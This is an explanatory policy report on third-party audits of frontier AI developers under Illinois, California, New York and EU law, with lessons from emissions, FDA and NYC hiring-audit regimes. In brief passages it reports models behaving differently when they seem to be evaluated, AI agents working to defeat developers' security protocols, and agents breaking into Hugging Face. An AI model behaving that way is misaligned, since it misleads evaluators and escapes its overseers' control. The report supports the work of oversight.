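# Mandatory third-party audits of high-risk technology and frontier AI: certifying auditors, reporting compliance and punishing obstruction

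## What is a mandatory third-party audit?

A mandatory third-party audit is a legally required examination in which a body that is part of neither the company nor the regulator checks the company against set criteria. Accountants have examined the books of public companies this way for decades, and governments have extended the method to greenhouse gas emissions, imported food, children's products and medical devices. Illinois and California have passed laws that provide for outside audits of advanced AI developers.

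Mandatory third-party audits work in much the same way everywhere. A rule states what a company must do. An auditor compares the conduct of the company, called the auditee, with the rule, and either the auditor or the auditee writes a compliance report stating whether the company meets its legal duties. Someone must also decide who may act as an auditor. Often a specialised body does this through accreditation, a formal finding that an auditor is competent to carry out a stated kind of audit. A regulator reads the compliance report and can order changes or impose penalties.

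In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, the legal scholar Lesley McAllister (2012) defines the third party as an external private auditor or consultant whom the regulated company pays. Her clearest example is the European Union's carbon market, which at the time covered more than 11,000 industrial sites. The operator of each site hired an accredited auditor and gave it access to the site's data. The auditor judged whether the site's annual emissions report was free of material misstatement, meaning an error above two or five percent, depending on the type of site. The operator then sent the report and the auditor's opinion to the national regulator.

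Regimes differ in who approves the auditors. California's air regulator accredits emissions auditors itself. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, studied eight American federal programmes and found that in many of them the agency approved accreditation bodies, which then approved the auditors.

### Frontier models and their weights

The AI audits now under discussion concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because competitors have released better ones.

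The core of such a model is its weights, an enormous set of numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs, such as a question or a block of code, into useful outputs. After training, the weights determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model, so an auditor has reason to ask who can access them. An auditor cannot tell from reading the weights whether the model would help someone break into a bank, so somebody has to run the model to find out.

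### One audit from start to finish

An imaginary law requires an imaginary developer, Larkfield, to publish its safety protocols and to hire an accredited auditor every year to check whether it follows them. In the protocols, Larkfield promises that staff will test each new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks before anyone at the company starts working with it, and that no more than forty named employees will be able to copy the weights.

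Larkfield invites bids from auditors on the official list. One bidder has to withdraw because it helped write the protocols. Larkfield picks another, and they sign a contract that sets the price, the dates, and which systems and staff the auditors will have access to.

The auditors read the policy documents and then check the records behind them. According to the access logs, 46 accounts have permission to copy the weights, six more than the protocols allow. The test results for the newest model look complete, but engineers had been using it for eleven days before the testing finished. A manager says in an interview that everyone considered those days a trial. The auditors have to decide whether a trial counts as "working with" the model, which the protocols do not make clear.

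Larkfield sees a draft and may correct factual errors. It proves that two of the six accounts were closed before the audit period began, so the auditors change the figure to four. It also argues that the trial did no harm, but the auditors keep their finding about the trial. The full report goes to Larkfield's board and the regulator, and the public gets a shorter version without the security details, which is roughly the division that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

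The regulator decides what happens next. It can demand the logs, send its own staff to repeat part of the work, fine Larkfield, or order it to close the accounts. It can also file the report and do nothing, in which case the four accounts stay open even though Larkfield has paid for an audit.

An emissions auditor would seldom face an argument like the one over the trial period, because that auditor can rely on a two or five percent threshold. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that AI auditors have no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

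### Other kinds of check

In an internal audit, a company's own staff check whether it complies. In the simplest version, the company declares that it does. The American Energy Star label for efficient appliances relied on such declarations until 2010, when Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, showed that the system was open to fraud. From 2011, as McAllister recounts, manufacturers needed certification from an outside body.

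Officials who inspect a company carry the state's power to punish and can collect evidence for a formal case, which auditors usually cannot do. If an outside auditor finds apparent violations at a medical device factory, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to send its own inspectors to gather the evidence again. But McAllister suggests that companies may share more with an auditor who has no power to punish them.

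In a model evaluation, evaluators give an AI model tasks and score the results. An audit can include evaluations, but it also covers the company around the model, including who decides on a release and what staff do with a model that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues argue that isolated evaluations cannot support every claim about safety, because a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it in-house. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Krywko describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average,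 but they mean that an evaluator may partly be measuring how a model responds to evaluators.

A voluntary assessment can involve the same people and tests as a mandatory audit, but the developer has more control over it. AI developers have mostly let outsiders see non-public material under individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues observe that this lets developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

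A company can also decline a voluntary audit. The FDA once gave about 8,000 device manufacturers the option of hiring an accredited auditor in place of a government inspector, and in eight years auditors carried out 80 independent inspections, according to McAllister. One industry representative wondered why a manufacturer would pay for an inspection that might end with the FDA shutting it down. This example slightly overstates the case for compulsory audits, since the FDA's own inspections were free and rare. An optional programme at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was widely used. Private certifiers issued 98.5 percent of approvals for radio and telecommunications equipment in 2011, because they took days where the agency had taken one to three months. Companies will volunteer for a check that gets a product to market sooner. A safety audit of a frontier model is more likely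 to delay its release, which is the practical case for making the audit compulsory.

### Why governments delegate, and what they give up

Governments usually mandate third-party audits because they have too few inspectors. According to McAllister, the FDA inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States in 2006, a little over one percent. In 2010, its roughly 1,000 inspectors covered 6 percent of registered food facilities. The agency inspected foreign factories making medium-risk medical devices at a rate of once every 27 years.

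Private firms already do this kind of work. The inspection industry goes back to the nineteenth century, when marine insurers hired inspectors to check that ships were seaworthy. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) points to fire safety and kosher food as fields where private certification became reliable while political opposition and limited resources held government back. Delegation also shifts much of the cost from the taxpayer to the company. For AI, Brundage and colleagues add that governments should not have to supply all the technical expertise and agility themselves. Several of their co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the market they propose, but others share their worry about government capacity.

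The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took up the question in 2012. It commissioned McAllister's *Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), and that December it adopted Recommendation 2012-7, *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). ACUS accepted the case for delegation but held that the agency remains ultimately responsible for the result. It advised agencies to compare an outside programme with doing the work themselves, and to include the cost of supervision in that comparison.

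Overseeing private auditors can take a lot of work. Before relying on them for imported shrimp, the FDA ran a pilot with six certification firms. Checking each firm's headquarters took at least four people three to five days. FDA staff then assessed 28 audits against eleven elements they considered critical, and a majority of the audits met only three. Some auditors were applying other countries' standards. In 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency considered using outside auditors for greenhouse gas reports but decided to verify the reports itself. It expected that outside auditors would add three to six months, and that it would have to screen them for conflicts of interest and still check the data for consistency afterwards.

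Governments also give up some control over what the rules mean. Mendelson, in *Supervising Outsourcing*, points out that private bodies can make policy implicitly when they verify compliance. Larkfield's auditors would do that when they decided whether an eleven-day trial broke the protocols. If another firm's auditors decided the other way, the same law would apply differently to two competitors until the regulator stepped in.

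Advice differs on how much an agency should delegate when the stakes are high. McAllister argues that the agency should keep full control if preventing a certain outcome is of paramount importance. ACUS is less strict and asks for more rigour and independence as the risk rises. Congress has tended to delegate anyway. It ordered the use of outside auditors for imported food, medical devices and children's products because it doubted that the agencies could cope.

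Frontier AI looks like a hard case on either view. The FCC's programme is the strongest example in favour of delegation in McAllister's survey, with seven to ten officials overseeing more than four times as many approvals as before. But its certifiers measure equipment against technical specifications, and the FCC generally reviews new technology itself until it has published a procedure for measuring it. No such procedure exists yet for much of what an AI auditor would need to judge. Direct government control would face the same problem, and the government would also have to employ the scarce experts itself. Delegation probably reduces the number of experts a regulator needs, but not to anywhere near zero.

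### Four places where a regime can fail

An audit regime depends on who audits, what the auditors may see, what they report, and what happens to anyone who cheats. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of AI audits that draws on older industries, found precedents for problems with the first three: the way companies select and pay auditors can compromise them, auditors can lack access or clear standards, and nondisclosure agreements can keep their findings secret. McAllister groups the remedies similarly, into rules on accreditation, selection, performance and reporting, with government oversight to enforce them.

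Choosing an auditor raises questions of competence and independence. When an audit misses a problem, it is hard for outsiders to tell which was lacking. Auditors gave a "superior" rating to a Peanut Corporation of America plant that investigators later linked to a salmonella outbreak. The auditors may have lacked the skill to spot the problem, or they may have been reluctant to upset a customer.

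Auditors can lack the access they need even when a company hands over every document. One study of farm suppliers found that auditors mostly checked records and seldom checked the practices those records described. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Some proposals would go further and station evaluators inside the company.

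Audit reports fail when they have too little detail to act on or don't reach anyone with the power to act. In a joint American and Canadian pilot for medical devices, the narrative part of auditors' reports ranged from three to twenty pages, and the FDA wanted more detail. ACUS suggests that agencies might have results sent to them directly, and says the public should learn at least as much about compliance as it would if officials had done the audits themselves. American food law goes further and requires auditors to tell the FDA immediately if they find a serious risk to public health.

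Laws provide for punishing bad auditors, but enforcement can be slow. Under the same food law, an auditor loses accreditation if food it certified is linked to an outbreak. In 2007 the American workplace safety regulator told a testing laboratory that the laboratory no longer appeared independent, because its new majority owner also held a large stake in a manufacturer of electrical products. Six years later the regulator had still not published a final decision.

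ACUS lists suspension and withdrawal of accreditation as sanctions for auditors, but lists none for obstruction, meaning conduct by which a company prevents, delays, misleads or improperly influences an audit. That gap may be tolerable for toys or toasters, since a regulator can buy one in a shop and test it. A regulator can't obtain Larkfield's access logs that way, and if the company deletes them before the auditors arrive, there may be no other way to learn how many people could copy the weights.

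## What do current laws require for frontier AI?

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors. It passed its law in 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to use them. Congress has passed no law on the subject. The European Union has given its own officials the power to inspect models.

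### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Operations used for fine-tuning and other later changes to the model count towards the computing total. A developer that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold is exempt from the audit, but must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model.

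From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

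The framework has to address ten topics, including the capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the developer chooses the thresholds and the precautions. An Illinois auditor, like Larkfield's, will therefore check whether a company keeps promises it wrote itself, and a developer that promises less will find the audit easier to pass.

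The audit duty begins on the same day as the framework duty or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year the developer must retain a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, the transparency report for each new model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on false statements about risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection come under other sections, so the audit does not directly cover them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, which is broader than the wording supports.

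The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. The developer must publish a version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but an auditor hired late in 2028 might not deliver it until 2029.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a rulebook. AI auditors have no equivalent, as Krywko reported, so for now each firm will have to decide what the phrase requires.

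Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", and a past consulting fee might not count as one, so the law would not clearly exclude the bidder that had helped to write Larkfield's protocols.

### What the auditors can see and what they write

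The Illinois act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But it also lets developers impose security protocols on the auditor, including but not limited to restricting note-taking, forbidding the copying or removal of documents, and requiring on-site review and confidentiality.

Some of this is sensible, because an auditor that kept a detailed account of how Larkfield guards its weights would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal them. But auditors who cannot take notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes, and anyone who later repeated part of their work would have little to start from. The act contains no test for when a restriction goes too far, apart from its stated purposes of protecting trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity,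 national security and public safety.

"Materials" is also a narrow word. It plainly covers documents and logs, but it may not cover interviews with staff or permission to run the model. Chiodo complained that companies undergoing AI audits supply documents when auditors need to talk to people. An Illinois auditor could argue for interviews, because the report must assess whether the company has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework, and an organisation chart would be weak evidence of that.

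The report, which the lead auditor must sign, has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations and include any recommended improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed.

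Words such as "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor a good deal of discretion. One firm might report Larkfield's eleven-day trial as a material deviation while another might leave it out, and both could say they had followed the act.

Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. Civil penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

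### How serious are the gaps in the Illinois act?

No public body approves the auditors, and the developer itself chooses a firm and decides that it is competent. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act, keeps a list of developers but has no list of auditors and no stated power to reject one. A developer can incur a penalty if it fails to have an independent audit "as required by" the act, so the attorney general could argue in court that an audit does not count if the firm was unqualified or had a conflict of interest. The attorney general could argue this only after the audit was over, perhaps a year or more after the developer chose the firm.

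The state also receives a redacted report. The developer, not the auditor, sends it to the agency and the attorney general, and may first make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Illinois General Assembly allowed redactions there too. The regulator therefore has no stated right to see more than the public does, although Brundage and colleagues recommend one.

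Larkfield could plausibly redact its auditors' finding about the four extra accounts as a cybersecurity detail. It would have to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, but officials might learn only that the report contained a finding about access controls.

The act does, however, exempt from public records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the agency or the attorney general possesses, along with any of the auditor's working papers that they hold. The legislators evidently expected the state to have such documents in some cases, but they did not require anyone to hand them over. A developer might volunteer them, or the attorney general might obtain them during a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of each report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. An official who suspects a problem may therefore eventually be able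 to see the full report, but cannot rely on it to detect the problem in the first place.

The penalty section does not mention denying access to an auditor. It covers failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making false statements about risk or about compliance with the framework, failing to have the required audit, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own framework. If Larkfield refused to show its access logs, the attorney general would again have to argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not meet the act's requirement. No court has settled the question, but the argument is reasonable because the right of access is in the same subsection as the duty to have an audit. Larkfield would reply that it had hired an auditor and received a signed report, and that the logs were not "reasonably necessary".

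Lying to the auditor is riskier for a company than refusing to answer. The ban on materially false or misleading statements is not limited to public statements, so it probably covers a manager who falsely tells an auditor that the company has followed its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban does not cover deleting a log, because that is not a statement, and the act has no general rule that a company must preserve evidence for its auditor. Canada's lapsed AI bill, by contrast, would have made it an offence to obstruct an independent auditor.

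All this matters only if someone tells the attorney general that a developer has refused access, and an Illinois auditor has no duty to inform the state. The auditor's report must describe the information it reviewed, but the act does not expressly require a list of what it requested and did not receive. An auditor that cared about its reputation would probably include one anyway, but the report would then pass through the company that had refused.

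The redacted report looks like the most serious of the three gaps. A court could read the existing text as covering an unfit auditor or a refusal of access, but the text gives officials who ask for the report no explicit right to see the parts the company removed.

### Can staff report what the auditor missed?

Employees might fill some of these gaps. Under the Illinois General Assembly's whistleblower rules, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information shows either. A covered employee who told the attorney general that managers had hidden logs from the auditor would have a good claim to protection.

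The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant or office administrator who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. It applies to reports made to the agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to reports made to the auditor. An engineer who tells an auditor that the logs are incomplete may therefore have less protection than one who calls the attorney general's hotline.

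Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a disclosure does not see it. The public records exemption for employee reports is drafted less carefully. It refers to Section 30 of the act, although the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

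### California regulates auditors first

California's main frontier AI law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in 2026. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects employees who report serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that the state lets developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, and has public bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment to verify those claims.

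SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but the developer can comply even if they were hardly involved. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate the evaluators themselves.

The first requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required. The final wording also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily, which matters because California does not require any audit of frontier developers.

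To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. The agency does not test whether the auditor is competent, and it must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer it to the attorney general, and can remove it from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

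The conduct rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, so the firm that helped write Larkfield's protocols would be disqualified. It may not assign anyone who, in the past twelve months, had a material role at the auditee in the matter under audit. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. Under the CalMatters text, licensed accountants and their firms satisfy these requirements if they follow their own profession's rules. If one of them breaks the AI auditing law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

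An auditor's report in California must disclose "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. The Illinois act lacks this clause. But the auditor has to give the report only to the auditee, and California has no general rule that the auditee must pass it on. Under CalMatters' version of the law, a registered auditor may not stop its employees from reporting the firm's violations to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the registry's complaints page, or punish them for doing so.

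The second California law addresses auditors' competence, which registration does not test. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An IVO is an AI auditor that has shown the state its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses.

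The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include misrepresentations in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at the companies it assessed. The law sets no date for the first designation.

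Applying for designation is optional, and the law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. Developers do have a small incentive to be audited, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. GovBuddy's text contains no immunity from liability.

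The two laws could still help with the Illinois audits. A developer that hired a California IVO would have good evidence that its auditor was competent, and the Illinois attorney general would have a benchmark for judging a developer that hired a different auditor. The register is less likely to help. California asks auditors to list the California laws they audit against, which suggests that an audit solely for Illinois would fall outside the register. An auditor that checked one framework against both states' laws would probably need to register.

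### California's executive order

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cite apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months ahead of the statutory deadline. The agency must also finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Newsom said this second change would move oversight of AI auditors up "by a full year", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*.

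The governor can order the agency to work faster but cannot change the statute, so the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, even if the register is ready a year earlier. The order also does not require developers to hire auditors.

That may change, as the order asks for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether state law should go further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals under consideration. Frontier developers might have to host an IVO inside their laboratories and have their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to a standard that an IVO considers adequate. An IVO might also test a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. If California adopted the verification proposal, its audits could reach further than those in Illinois, because the verifier would have a say in the standard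 as well as the result.

The experts will also consider whether developers should report more kinds of incident, including loss-of-control events such as the July 2026 attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Illinois's act has a similar gap because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company could have a serious break-in without having to report it to the state, and its later audit would not directly cover incident reporting.

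OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two California bills, OpenAI after changing its position, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. Neither bill compels the companies to do anything, which makes their support easier to understand.

### New York and Massachusetts

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. It obliges large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Like Illinois, New York gives them 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days, as Levi and colleagues note. But New York does not require an annual third-party audit, and neither does SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. (New York City does require audits of some hiring algorithms, but those concern bias.)

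Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. This is probably right about frameworks and incident reports, where the laws largely overlap. Only one state so far requires audits, but that may be enough to set a national standard, since a developer that uses one framework for the whole country would in practice have that same framework audited.

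A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would demand more than Illinois, which requires an annual audit of whether the company follows its framework. The bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports it and OpenAI supports a narrower version, according to Ya Libnan. The shorter interval makes sense because a developer can release several models in a year. But it would require far more evaluators, and reliable evaluations, which are difficult to build, would be needed three times as often.

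### The federal government

Congress has not enacted an audit requirement, but Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed one in their FRONTIER Act.

The White House has a voluntary alternative. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, so a company that obstructed its auditor would break a public promise but would not be fined.

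President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then published a National Policy Framework calling for a single national standard that would override "burdensome" state rules, according to *Executive Order N-5-26*, a note by the law firm Akin on an earlier California order. Neither document repeals a state law. Illinois enacted SB 315 despite the administration's opposition, and its audit requirement will stand unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or the state repeals it.

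The Illinois General Assembly also prepared for a federal law. A developer may satisfy the state's act by complying with federal rules that the Illinois agency has designated as equivalent. The agency can designate only rules that require independent third-party audits, on terms substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter. The White House accord does not seem to qualify, because it requires nothing. A federal statute that expressly displaced state law could override this condition along with the rest of the act.

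### The European Union inspects for itself

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models directly, but the Act does not require frontier developers to hire an annual auditor. The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after its scientific panel raises an alert. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

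The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. They have similar skills to third-party auditors, but the Commission chooses them and they report to it. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. Its request must give reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing.

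Article 101 of the EU AI Act makes refusing access a separate offence. If a developer intentionally or negligently fails to make a model available for evaluation, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million for conduct that Illinois could punish with at most $1 million on a first violation. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The drawback is that the Commission evaluates a model only when officials decide to, while Illinois requires an audit every year.

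The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, provides for routine outside evaluation. Signatories whose models pose serious EU-wide risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception accounts for the shortage of experts, but it also gives companies an incentive not to find any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

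A separate part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Some of these systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. For many others, the company does the assessment itself. Under Article 99(5), a company can be fined up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a notified body or national authority. A frontier model does not need a notified body's approval merely because it is powerful, but a medical device that contains one may.

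An amending law postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, including employees whose jobs fall outside the Illinois definition of a covered employee.

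The table compares the laws now on the books. It leaves out the White House accord and the bills that have not passed.

| Law | Who must undergo an audit? | Who approves the auditors? | Who sees the report? | What does obstruction cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The act names no penalty for denying access. Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if a court finds that the audit did not meet the act's requirements |
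| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | The state will register auditors without testing them, and may designate those that apply to become IVOs | The company that commissioned the audit | Nothing for the company; an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration or designation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No approval system | No audit report | No audit to obstruct |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody routinely; the Commission can evaluate a model when it sees grounds | The Commission appoints any outside experts | The Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
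| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of some systems, before sale, once the delayed duties apply | Member states designate notified bodies | The maker; national authorities can demand the documents | Up to 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, for misleading a notified body |

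## What happened when algorithms and platforms had to be audited?

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that scores or screens candidates for a job or promotion. Every year the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

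### The impact ratio

The main statistic New York's auditors have to calculate is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 40 percent for men and 30 percent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

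American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this "four-fifths rule", which is a rule of thumb, or set any other minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 must publish it but can keep using the software. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

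The legislators were relying on job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with biased software, which would lead those employers to buy better software. This could work only if employers published the audits and job seekers found them.

### Employers decided whether the law covered them

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and the researchers who organised the exercise found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13 (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants.

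Nobody can tell whether about 95 percent of these employers broke the law. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Two employers could therefore buy identical software and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to the interview. An outsider can't check how much weight the recruiters really give the interview.

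Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". When an employer has posted no audit, the public cannot tell whether it has broken the law. The employer might not use such software, might have decided that the definition does not cover its software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad result and withheld it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed it did not need an audit.

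The rule caused this failure. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) describes how software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions and industry commenters asked the city to keep the "substantially assist" test, which civil society groups wanted removed. The city also did not collect the audits centrally or require employers to send it copies. Illinois has avoided much of this problem in its frontier AI law by basing coverage on computing power and revenue, which are harder to reinterpret.

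Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. One continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The legal risk has since changed. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects, but New York State wrote that kind of claim into its human rights law that December.

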